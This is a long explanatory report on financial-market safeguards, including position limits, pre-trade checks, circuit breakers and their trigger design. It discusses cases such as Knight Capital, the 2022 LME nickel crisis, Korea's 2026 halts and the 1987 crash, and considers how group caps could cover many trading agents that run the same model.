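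Many exchanges use accountability levels instead of hard limits in large, liquid markets. When a trader passes such a level, the exchange may ask for an explanation and tell the trader not to add to the position. This avoids blocking harmless trades, but it relies on someone requesting the explanation and understanding it before prices move.

Hard limits leave less room for discussion. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), slides from the futures industry's trade association, states that breaching one is an offence whatever the trader intended. Its examples include a $1.5 million penalty for a swap dealer that held too many natural gas contracts in 2023 and had no adequate early warning system. CME fined a retail trader $20,000 for a breach within a single day, although the trader made no profit.

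### Whose positions count as one

To stop traders from evading a per-account cap by opening more accounts, US rules add together the positions of all accounts that one person controls or owns at least 10% of. The whole position counts, so an investor who owns 10% of a partnership with 800 corn contracts has used 800 of the 1,200 allowed in the spot month. The rules also treat traders who act under an express or implied agreement as one trader.

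A company can keep a subsidiary's positions separate from its own if the two trade independently. According to FIA, neither may know the other's trading decisions, their trading systems must be developed separately, and they may not share the employees who control trading. These conditions mainly prevent people from passing information, but two copies of the same program can make identical trades without communicating.

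Another rule comes closer to this problem by requiring a person who holds or controls several accounts or funds with "substantially identical trading strategies" to add their positions together. But CFTC staff have suspended part of its enforcement since 2017. Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) includes this requirement in the relief that staff extended in July 2025. The relief also lets firms that claim an exemption wait to file a notice until the CFTC or an exchange asks for it. PolicyRisk's *CFTC Opens Comments on Trader Paperwork Collection Plan* summarises a 2026 CFTC notice as stating that firms are not submitting the aggregation reports because of the relief.

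Swaps are another blind spot, because an exchange cannot see what a trader holds elsewhere. For that reason, the CFTC's 2021 rule delayed exchange-set limits on them. The CFTC promised to look again after two years, but by March 2026 FIA had heard nothing further. In the meantime, events in London had made the danger of such a blind spot obvious.

### The London nickel crisis of March 2022

Tsingshan, a Chinese producer of nickel and stainless steel, had taken a short position in nickel, a bet that the price would fall, partly to protect the value of its own output. The position was reportedly more than 150,000 tonnes. Only about 30,000 tonnes of this was directly on the London Metal Exchange (LME). The rest was in private deals with banks, which covered their own risk by selling on the exchange. If ten banks had shared the other 120,000 tonnes equally, the LME would have seen ten positions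 of 12,000 tonnes, with no sign that they all traced back to one company.

Russia, a major nickel supplier, invaded Ukraine in late February, and the price of nickel climbed from around $25,000 a tonne to about $48,000 at the close on 7 March. That rise costs a short seller of 150,000 tonnes about $3.5 billion. Banks and brokers demanded more margin. Short sellers who could not pay, or feared they soon could not, had to buy nickel back, which raised the price further. Tsingshan's own nickel had also become more valuable, but the company could not quickly turn it into cash, and most of its output was not a type the LME accepted for delivery.

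Early on 8 March the price passed $100,000. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It argued that the trades would have led to nearly $20 billion in margin calls and caused several members to fail. Traders who had sold at the high prices lost their profits. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued for about $470 million, but the High Court ruled for the LME in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024.

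An order check also failed during the crisis. The LME normally used price bands, which reject orders too far from the current price. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that junior staff on duty overnight had suspended the bands, after which the price rose faster. In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, the first time it had fined a UK exchange.

After the crisis, the LME introduced daily price limits and required regular reports of private positions. New UK rules, which take effect on 6 July 2026, make the exchanges responsible for setting position limits instead of the FCA. According to FIA's summary, the rules cover 14 critical contracts and related ones, require accountability levels, put a ceiling on every exemption and let exchanges request data on private deals. The exemption ceilings and data requests would have been the most useful in 2022, since an ordinary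 cap on visible positions might not have caught Tsingshan.

### Whether limits calm markets

The evidence for position limits is weaker than their long history might suggest. In its 2021 rule, the CFTC found them necessary for the 25 contracts, but this is a regulatory judgement, not a measured reduction in volatility. *Speculators, Prices, and Market Volatility* (Brunetti, Büyükşahin and Harris, 2016), which used data from 2005 to 2009 that identified types of trader, found little evidence that speculators destabilised prices. Hedge funds' trading tended to be associated with lower volatility. The study tested the usual reason for limits but did not test the limits themselves.

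A 2020 review of actual limits by the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU regulator, found that they had little effect on most contracts but harmed new and illiquid ones. The EU then narrowed its limits to farm products and the most important other contracts. In the US, the CFTC raised the limits on eight of its nine older farm contracts in March 2021. A before-and-after study of that change would be difficult because the war in Ukraine disrupted grain markets less than a year later, and the only unchanged contract, oats, is a small market and a poor comparison for corn.

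Limits can also remove buyers. If a farmer wants to sell 1,000 contracts and the most willing buyer is 200 below its limit, the other 800 have to go to someone offering a lower price. Something roughly similar happened in the Flash Crash, when high-frequency traders who chose to keep their holdings small stopped adding to them and sold. A regulator's cap would not have forced them to sell, but it would also have stopped them from buying more. The new UK rules include an exemption for liquidity providers, which reduces this problem.

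The case for using position limits against manipulation is stronger, because a trader limited to a quarter of the deliverable supply cannot corner a market alone through those contracts. Position limits were not designed to stop many unconnected traders from selling on the same signal.

### Checks before an order leaves the broker

Position limits act more slowly than a faulty program, which can do enormous damage before anyone reviews its holdings. In the US, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send to an exchange. According to a summary on Mondaq, the controls must address erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds.

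The EU's RTS 6, a technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires them to check each order's price, value and volume, cap the number of messages they send, and apply limits on market and credit risk. After a set number of repeated executions, a strategy must switch off until a person restarts it. Firms also need a kill function that can cancel all their unfilled orders at every venue.

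A size check alone misses small orders that add up. Suppose a broker blocks any order worth more than $1 million. A program that sends 10,000 orders of $5,000 each passes every check and builds a position of $50 million. The broker has to keep a running total that includes orders that have not yet traded, since they could all trade within the next second. A loss limit is a useful backstop, but it takes effect only after the price has moved against the position.

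### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost control of the system that sent its share orders to the market. The system divided a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled, but Knight had earlier moved the function that did this and never retested the code.

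The server therefore kept trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* found that 212 small customer orders turned into millions of orders over 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a cap on order size would have caught almost none of the orders. Comparing the number of shares already bought or sold with the number customers wanted would have revealed the fault at once.

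Courthouse News, quoting the order, reports that Knight ended up about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74 others. Knight lost over $460 million. A check on the net position would have shown only $350 million, because the long and short positions mostly offset each other, while the gross position, their sum, was $6.65 billion. Knight had a $2 million gross limit on the account that collected these trades, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. At an average growth of $148 million a minute, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

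While looking for the fault, staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code on those servers began sending orders too. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* concludes that firms need controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

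### A thousand units each, half a million together

Suppose 500 agents each hold 1,000 units of an asset, the maximum allowed. They run the same model and receive the same news, and all decide to sell. No agent has broken its limit and every order passes its broker's checks, yet 500,000 units reach the market at once. If each 10,000 units sold lowers the price by 1% of its starting value, the price falls by half.

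The cap works much better when agents decide independently. If each is equally likely to buy or sell 1,000 units, most of the trades cancel out, and the typical imbalance (one standard deviation) is

1,000 × √500 ≈ 22,400 units.

Even slight similarity between agents removes much of this protection. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' decisions, the typical imbalance rises sevenfold, to about 160,000 units. Dividing one large position among many agents may therefore reduce the risk far less than the individual caps suggest.

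Adding accounts together would help if one company owned all 500 agents. Capping the owner at 50,000 units would cut the largest sale by 90% and the fall in this example from 50% to 5%. But if 500 unrelated customers each run one copy of the same commercial model, the US tests would probably treat them as 500 separate traders, because they have no common owner and no agreement, and the model's supplier does not control their accounts. The rule on identical strategies would not apply either, because each customer has only one account.

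A cap on the whole group would need a register that links each account to its owner, its controller and the model it runs. It would also need a live total of the group's positions across every venue, including private deals. That total has to include orders that haven't traded yet. Otherwise, if the group has room for 1,000 more units and two agents check at the same moment, each may buy 1,000 and push the group over its cap. To prevent this, the platform can reserve room for each order and release it if the order is cancelled.

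The platform must also decide how to divide a group's cap among its agents. Allocating it first come, first served would start another race for speed, while dividing a 50,000-unit cap equally would give each agent only 100 units, even if most agents never used theirs. If the register later shows that a group is over its cap, the platform should block new purchases and let the group reduce its holdings gradually, since forcing it to sell the excess immediately could cause the crash the cap was meant to prevent.

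A less intrusive option is to set an accountability level for each model, such as 10% of all positions. The operator could publish the share held by agents running each model and question the model's largest users when that share passes the level. Comparing past trades could help the operator find groups that the register misses, although agents can trade alike on calm days for harmless reasons, and agents that usually trade differently can trade alike in a crisis.

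The cap for any group has to reflect how much the market can absorb under stress, when the order book may be as empty as the E-mini's was in the Flash Crash.

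## Halting trading: choosing the trigger, scope, length and reopening of a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops everyone at once, so the exchange does not need to know who owns each trading program or which model it runs, as it would to cap a group's holdings. But it also stops people who were about to buy and people who need to sell for ordinary reasons.

Market-wide stock trading halts last much longer than the five-second futures pause of 2010. The US rules for these halts are useful to study because the exchanges have rewritten them several times, usually after a day when trading stopped too early or not at all.

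### The US thresholds and their history

US exchanges halt all trading in shares and share options when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the rules. The group consisted of exchange representatives, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

| Fall from previous close | Index level if it closed at 6,000 | What happens |
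|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt, only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt, only before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day, whatever the time |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If trading resumes at 5,580, the index can fall another 6.5% before the next halt.

The exchanges wrote the first version after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6%. From 1988, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same point falls became smaller in percentage terms, so the rule grew stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. By October 1997, a 250-point fall would have been only about 3.2%.

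The exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points by then, but these were still low. On 27 October 1997 the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points by 3:30 and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day because less than an hour of trading remained. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence of a shortage of buyers.

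In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds and set them much wider, at 10%, 20% and 30%. The Dow fell about 9% in the Flash Crash, too little to trigger a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered one, because the first threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large futures sale began. The current rules, from 2012, lowered the thresholds and moved the cut-off to 3:25 p.m.

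### What to measure, and against which price

The MWCB Working Group considered using the E-mini or SPY as the trigger instead of the index, but rejected both because a temporary order imbalance can push a single product's price away from the value of its underlying stocks. An index of 500 stocks is harder to move by accident, but it can lag at the start of the day because it updates as each stock begins trading. If stocks that make up 70% of the index open 10% lower and the rest have not opened yet, the index shows a fall of only 7%.

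The US system checks the index every second and acts on the first reading below the threshold. Korea's main index, the KOSPI, must stay down at least 8% for a minute before trading stops, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026), which retells a report in The Rio Times. Waiting a minute filters out errors, but a fast crash can do a lot of damage in that time.

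The reference price determines which falls trigger a halt. It can be static, such as yesterday's close, or dynamic, moving with recent prices. US exchanges use a dynamic reference for single shares, under a rule called limit up-limit down. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes the rule. The exchange averages the share's price over the last five minutes and sets a band around that average, 5% either way in the tightest category. If the best available price stays outside the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

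For a share that has averaged $40, a 5% band runs from $38 to $42. This band would have prevented Accenture's sudden drop from about $40 to one cent in 2010. It would not stop a steady decline, because the band follows the average price down. A share that loses 3% every five minutes is down 31% after an hour without leaving its band.

Measuring from yesterday's close catches that slide, but the reference price resets every day. In the week ending 20 November 2026, all three main US share indices lost 8% or more, as Ziady and Towfighi reported in *Nvidia shares soar 29% premarket after Huang reinstated as CEO*. A 7% daily threshold doesn't halt trading when a fall like that is spread over five days. This is probably right for a market absorbing bad news, but a designer worried about slow cascades would need an additional trigger that measures falls over a longer period.

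### Which markets should stop together

If only shares stopped trading, investors could still sell futures and options, whose prices would keep falling with fewer buyers. US halts therefore cover more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options. Index futures stop too, but in March 2020 CME did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff listened to a conference call and stopped the contracts by hand about a minute after each trigger. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

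The futures rules also had a different threshold, as the E-mini could fall no more than 5% overnight, whereas shares could fall 7% before a halt. The E-mini reached its 5% limit before three of the four halts in March 2020. Each time, investors could no longer use its price to judge how much lower shares were likely to open, which is one of its main uses. CME widened the overnight limit to 7% that October. It also began reopening futures five minutes before shares after a halt, so that share traders have a price to go by.

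European exchanges coordinate less, and their halts cover single shares. Guillaumie and colleagues studied shares listed on several venues when only the main one had halted trading. The other venues stayed open, but trading on them nearly stopped because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. They call this a "hidden CB" (circuit breaker). A halt on the main exchange can therefore spread without a rule requiring it, though traders sometimes move to venues that are still open.

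### Korea's sidecar

A sidecar suspends only program trading, in which computers send orders for whole baskets of shares, often to exploit gaps between share and futures prices. The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the Korea Exchange suspends program trading for five minutes if futures on the KOSPI 200 index fall 5% or more for at least a minute. UA.News' *South Korea’s Kospi falls 8%; trading halts triggered on Kospi and Kosdaq*, retelling the Korea Herald, says the measure holds up only program sell orders.

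The sidecar is meant to stop arbitrageurs from spreading a fall in futures prices to the share market, as they did in the Flash Crash, while leaving other buyers and sellers alone. It is much narrower than a full halt, so it does less harm when it turns out to be unnecessary, but it doesn't restrain investors who are selling for other reasons.

### How long to stop, and how to start again

Halts have become shorter as trading has become faster. The first US halts lasted one or two hours, and the current ones last 15 minutes. Korea halts trading for 20 minutes and then holds a 10-minute auction. Halts in single European shares last about four minutes at most venues, but Guillaumie and colleagues found averages of 10 minutes in Milan and 12 in Brussels. There is no standard design. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which the World Federation of Exchanges and Goethe University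 Frankfurt counted 56 kinds of circuit breaker at 44 venues.

A longer halt gives people more time to find out what is happening, raise cash and decide whether to buy, but it also keeps them from changing their positions for longer. The right length depends on who has to respond, because programs can replace their orders in seconds while a pension fund may need to hold a meeting first.

Exchanges differ on what traders may do during a halt. In Korea, they may cancel orders but not enter new ones, so the order book can only shrink until the auction. Some US exchanges accept both new orders and cancellations throughout.

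Most halts end with an auction, as the 2010 futures pause did. Many European venues stop taking auction orders at a random moment, which makes it harder to gain an advantage by changing an order at the last instant. If the resulting price is too far from the last price, they extend the auction.

Extending the reopening auction when the price falls outside set limits seems to make a further pause less likely. In March 2020, two US exchanges did this for funds, while Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds without the extension were more likely to hit a single-stock pause within the next half hour, though the funds may have differed in other ways. Nasdaq has since adopted the extension.

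### Why a halt can help

A halt gives information time to spread. When prices are falling fast, a willing buyer may hold back because the price at which an order will execute is unknown. An auction removes much of that uncertainty. This argument is strongest when prices have moved for reasons unrelated to value, such as a faulty program or a shortage of buyers. If shares are falling because companies are worth less, a halt only delays the new price.

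Halts may also stop a market run, which resembles a bank run. Suppose a fund doesn't need cash today but fears that many other investors will need it tomorrow. If it waits, it will have to sell after them at a lower price, so it sells today. Other funds reason the same way, and the price falls even though nobody needed cash.

Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model this with two periods and a market maker who lowers the price as its holdings grow. If nobody needs cash in the second period, the early sales were wasteful, and a halt in the first period would have prevented them. But whoever sets the rule cannot always tell early sellers from investors who need the money now, so the best threshold depends on how likely investors are to need cash in each period.

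If many investors probably need cash at once, the threshold should be loose so that they can sell. If a shared need later is moderately likely, the threshold should be tight, because early selling is then common and wasteful. But if there is only a small but real chance of a later need, a tight threshold can, surprisingly, encourage a run. An investor who sells early and turns out to be wrong might otherwise get 90 for a share worth 100. If trading stops at 97, the investor can lose at most 3, so selling early becomes cheap insurance and more investors do it. Bongaerts and colleagues think this fits what happened in China in 2016.

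### How a threshold can pull the price towards it

The magnet effect is the tendency of a price to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can arise when all traders plan ahead, without the panicked rush to leave the market that many people use to explain it. The 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang sets out the basic mechanism.

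The model has two groups of investors who disagree about what a share will pay at the end of the day. Optimists borrow from pessimists to buy more shares. With no circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. Say the optimists value the share at 100 and hold 80% of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at 90. The price is then

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98.

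Under a rule that closes the market for the rest of the day if the price reaches a threshold, optimists who have borrowed money cannot sell shares after the closure to limit their losses. If bad news arrives, they might be unable to repay. To avoid that risk, they have to clear their debts by the time the market closes, which means selling the shares they bought with borrowed money. Only the pessimists are there to buy, so the price drops to their valuation of 90, even though they hold just a fifth of the wealth.

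Optimists anticipate this, so they start to cut their borrowing earlier, and the price begins to fall before it reaches the threshold. A rough calculation, which is not the model's own formula, shows why volatility rises too. Suppose the price moves from 98 towards 90 in proportion to the chance of a closure. At a 25% chance it is 96. Bad news then lowers both valuations by one point and raises the chance to 50%. The average valuation is now 97 and the expected closure takes off another 4, so the price falls three points to 93, although the news lowered valuations by only one.

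The effect is larger when the pessimists hold little of the wealth. If they held half, they would already have pulled the ordinary price down to 95, and a closure would lower it by 5 points instead of 8. So a market dominated by confident investors with borrowed money may be more exposed to the magnet effect than one where pessimism has already lowered prices.

In the model, a tight threshold makes very large daily price ranges rarer, almost by definition, since it stops trading. But it also makes mid-sized ranges more common and raises volatility. According to the draft, price records from before a circuit breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trigger, because traders had no halt to anticipate.

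The paper's conclusion about whether investors end up worse off changed between the draft and the published version. In the draft, the circuit breaker reduces welfare because it stops people from sharing risk. In the published version, closing the market hurts investors if they trade mainly to share risk, but it can protect them from their own mistakes if they trade mainly on irrational beliefs.

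In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, and the market has no faults that a halt could fix. The model shows a harm that designers might overlook, but does not establish whether that harm outweighs the benefits of a halt in a real panic. The harm should also be smaller with a 15-minute halt than with a full closure, since borrowers soon get another chance to sell.

### Triggers other than price

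In an interview for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Chen concluded from the model that the threshold should be wider in markets where news normally moves prices a lot. Chen also said that price alone is probably a poor trigger, so regulators should look for more direct signs that the market has stopped working.

The US record supports the second point. On 18 March 2020, a 7% fall in share prices triggered a trading halt at 12:56 p.m., although a few minutes earlier the quantity available at the best prices was close to its January level in most groups of shares. In the Flash Crash, buy orders in the E-mini almost ran out, but the price trigger did not halt the whole market.

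A circuit breaker can instead trigger on volatility, for example when prices over ten minutes vary five times as much as usual. This adapts to markets with different normal levels of volatility and lets a steady, news-driven fall continue. But in the model by Chen and colleagues, fear of a halt itself raises volatility. A volatility trigger could therefore worsen the magnet effect, because that fear would bring the halt closer more directly than it does under a price rule.

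The trigger could also be the number of buy orders left, though traders could distort that number by spoofing or by withdrawing real orders. Draus and Van Achter (2015), as summarised by Guillaumie and colleagues, suggest using indices of investor fear or market stress to set how tight the circuit breaker should be. Such an index could adjust the price threshold for a whole day without being the trigger, which would make it harder to manipulate within minutes.

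### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January. After the 15-minute halt, its loss grew from 5% to 7% in only seven minutes. It hit both again on 7 January, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes, half of which was the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. The index rose 2% the next day.

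The Chinese thresholds had the same weakness as the American ones of 1997. The second threshold was close to the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. After the first halt, a further fall of about 2% would end trading, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do it immediately. The market's fall fits the magnet effect but doesn't prove it, because bad news could also have caused the fall.

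### The United States, March 2020

The present US rules first stopped the market in the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Three halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March, trading stopped after one second, before most S&P 500 shares had finished their opening auctions, so the halt mainly postponed the opening by 15 minutes. The MWCB Working Group considered blocking halts so soon after the opening but decided against it. After each halt, every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes.

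### Korea and the United States in 2026

Korea used its market-wide halt ten times between January and early November 2026, while the US has had market-wide halts on only five days since 1988. The Korea Times reported Korean halts on 8 June, 26 June (the fifth), 13 July (the seventh) and 29 July, which *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (The Korea Times, 2026) counts as the eighth. *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (The Korea Times, 2026) covers the ninth, and *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026) covers the tenth. The table shows how the most recent interventions ended.

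| Date | Measure and starting time | KOSPI around the trigger | KOSPI at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Sidecar 9:07 a.m., halt 12:38 p.m. | More than 8% down at the halt | 7.57% down |
| 6 November | Halt 9:03 a.m. | More than 8% down | About 6% down |
| 20 November | Sidecar 11:54 a.m. | 4.54% down | 5.21% down |
| 23 November | Sidecar 11:33 a.m. | 5.11% down | 3.3% down |

On 15 October the sidecar did not prevent the full halt three and a half hours later. After trading resumed, the index was still down about 8% at 1:17 p.m. and recovered only slightly by the close. On 6 November it recovered more, from a low of 8.8% down (Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds*) to a close about 6% down (Protos' *LIVE*). The index ended the day lower after the sidecar on 20 November, but recovered part of its loss on 23 November, when The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side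 sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) recorded a second sidecar in a row.

None of this stopped the longer decline. The KOSPI reached its highest close of the year on 22 June, two weeks after the 8 June halt, and by 23 November it had fallen 48% from that peak. Investors had come to doubt spending on artificial intelligence, and Korea's market depends heavily on two makers of memory chips. If those doubts were justified, a halt could only have slowed the adjustment. Ten halts in a year suggest that the 8% trigger was too low for a market this volatile.

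Officials responded mainly with financial support. International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026) reports that Lee Eog-weon, head of the Financial Services Commission, first warned against using the market stabilisation fund for ordinary swings, then said the authorities would use it if volatility became excessive. The government has a 100 trillion won (about $68 billion) stabilisation programme. Ziady and Towfighi mention recent measures to support the market. Neither report describes a change to the halt or sidecar rules.

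The US market also fell sharply that month, but apparently without a market-wide halt, at least up to 23 November. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% on 5 November, according to Mint's *AI bubble fears trigger $2.3 trillion Wall Street selloff*. That was its worst day since April 2025, but well short of the 7% fall that triggers a halt. It lost 3.7% on 20 November.

A limit on rising futures prices did take effect. At about 9:20 a.m. on 23 November, futures on the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, rose 7% after the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) describes a price limit, which blocks trades above a certain price, though it calls this a halt. The share market opened normally ten minutes later.

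### What the studies can and cannot establish

The MWCB Working Group gave the most favourable verdict, concluding that the March 2020 halts calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted prices became steadier after each reopening. Combined trading in the opening and reopening auctions was about as large as in ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts did not seem to drive liquidity away. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, with advisers from firms that trade on them. The report is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. Its analysis compares volatility after the halts with the rest of that turbulent spring, while its conclusion compares it with January.

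Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before that month's halts and thinks the market would probably have managed without them.

For the much larger ESMA study, Guillaumie and colleagues collected 8,896 halts in single shares and funds at 20 European venues between April and December 2016. They compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after it, and found lower volatility but wider spreads afterwards.

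Part of the drop in volatility would have happened anyway. Suppose a share normally moves 0.1% a minute, then jumps 3% and triggers a halt. The jump falls within the ten minutes before the halt, so measured volatility is lower in the ten minutes after it even if the halt achieved nothing. The study also had to leave out halts that followed one another within ten minutes and halts at the start and end of each day. This removed about half the cases, including many of the most stressful ones, which circuit breakers are mainly for.

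Measuring a halt's effect properly would require seeing the same day without it. If an index falls 7%, trading stops and the index then recovers to 5% down, nobody knows whether it would otherwise have recovered to 4% down or fallen to 10%. Days without halts are a poor comparison because halts happen on the worst days. Closing prices are also weak evidence because new information kept arriving on all nine of the halt days described here, in 1997, 2016, 2020 and autumn 2026. Six of those days ended below the level of the first halt and three ended above it.

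The magnet effect also makes halts harder to evaluate. If traders sell faster because they expect a halt, the rule adds to the volatility before the halt. A before-and-after comparison then overstates the halt's benefit, because the rule caused some of the volatility that subsides.

Guillaumie and colleagues describe a better comparison by Brogaard and Roshak. US regulators introduced single-stock circuit breakers for different groups of shares at different times, so Brogaard and Roshak could compare covered shares with uncovered ones as prices approached the limit. They found no magnet effect. Extreme price moves became rarer and smaller, apparently because well-informed traders traded less to avoid being caught in a halt.

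Other tests produced different results. Cho and colleagues found that Taiwanese shares accelerated towards their upper price limits but only weakly towards their lower ones. In India, Nath found that trading sped up near lower limits but not upper ones, and Du and colleagues found a magnet effect in Korea. These markets had different rules, and a price that is already moving fast will often keep moving whether or not there is a limit ahead.

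Vereckey reports that Chen and his co-authors studied E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They found that as the market approached the threshold for a market-wide halt, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, which matches their model. But big falls tend to be volatile even when no threshold is near. Between the start of the single-stock bands and the Working Group's report, the S&P 500 fell 6% or more on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020, so the evidence from closest to the threshold comes from a single crisis.

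The MWCB Working Group rejects the magnet effect on weaker grounds. It notes that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without continuing to 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without continuing to 13%. But a magnet effect would only make a halt more likely, so two near misses do not rule it out. On balance, the effect seems plausible for thresholds that close the market for the day and unproven for short halts when the next threshold is still far away.

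### Setting each parameter

An operator writing a halt rule can make the choices in this order. The figures are invented unless a market is named.

1. Decide what failure the halt should catch. If it is a shortage of buyers, combine price with a measure of buying interest. For example, stop trading after a 7% fall only if buy orders have averaged less than a fifth of their normal quantity over the last minute, and after a 13% fall in any case. The averaging makes brief manipulation harder.

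2. Choose the threshold by how often it should trigger. Suppose that over ten years a market fell 5% or more on 40 days, 7% or more on eight, and 10% or more on one. An operator who wants about one halt every two years should look between 7% and 10%, and nearer 10%, since the rule may itself make halts more frequent. Express the threshold as a percentage and repeat the count every year.

3. Match the reference price to the speed of the danger. A five-minute average catches a sudden jump, and yesterday's close catches a fall that builds up over hours. Using both covers more cases but also produces more halts, so count them together in step 2.

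4. List every market where traders could make the same bet, and send all of them the same automatic signal. If one loop between two markets causes most of the trouble, try suspending only the trades that link them, as Korea's sidecar does.

5. Set the length by the slowest participants whose orders the market needs. If 90% of the usual buyers respond within eight minutes in a drill, ten minutes is a reasonable start. Make sure they can check their data and enter orders before trading resumes.

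6. Reopen with an auction, and extend it if the price lands too far from the last one. Publish the likely reopening price during the auction so that buyers can see whether their orders are needed. Limit the number of extensions, or the halt could become a closure that nobody chose.

7. Leave room before the next threshold. If prices typically move 2% in the half hour after a halt, a second threshold only 2 points lower will often trigger by chance. The US leaves 6 points between its first two thresholds. Reserve closure for the day for a much larger fall, because being locked in is what gives traders the strongest reason to sell early.

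8. Build in a comparison. A market-wide halt has no control group, but an exchange can create one for single shares by drawing each share's threshold at random every morning, say between 9% and 11%. Of the shares that fall 10%, about half will have stopped and half will still be trading, and the operator can compare what happens to them next. If the exchange publishes the range but not the draws, traders also have no exact price to race towards, though market makers may dislike the uncertainty and offer less. European practice is split on this, since only about half the venues in the ESMA study disclose their thresholds.

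## Finding protective rules that cause cascades

Most automatic triggers belong to individual participants, who set them to protect themselves, whereas an exchange sets its halt threshold for the whole market. A fund sells once its losses reach a certain size, and a solar plant disconnects when the voltage on its line gets too high. Each rule may suit its owner and still harm everyone, because it makes the owner sell or disconnect when others are already doing so.

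### A rule that sells into a fall

For example, a fund might have wealth of 100 and a policy of never dropping below a floor of 80. The difference, 20, is its cushion. The fund holds shares worth four times the cushion, or 80, and keeps the other 20 in cash. If share prices fall 10%, its shares are worth 72, its wealth is 92 and its cushion is 12. Four times 12 is 48, so the fund has to sell shares worth 24, a third of the shares it holds.

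The rule does protect the fund. It has less at stake as its cushion shrinks, and it stays above 80 unless prices drop more than 25% before it can trade. For a multiple m, a cushion C and a fall d, the required sale is

m × (m − 1) × C × d.

With m = 4, the fund would sell 4 × 3 × 20 × 0.1 = 24, compared with only 4 if m = 2.

Rules of this kind are called portfolio insurance. The versions used in 1987 took their formulas from option pricing, but they also sold after prices fell and bought after prices rose.

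### The crash of October 1987

By October 1987, US institutions had $60 billion to $90 billion under portfolio insurance, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. The figures come from the Brady commission (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). Pension funds with this insurance had typically bought more shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after poor trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. The typical insurance formula required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after such a fall, so insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

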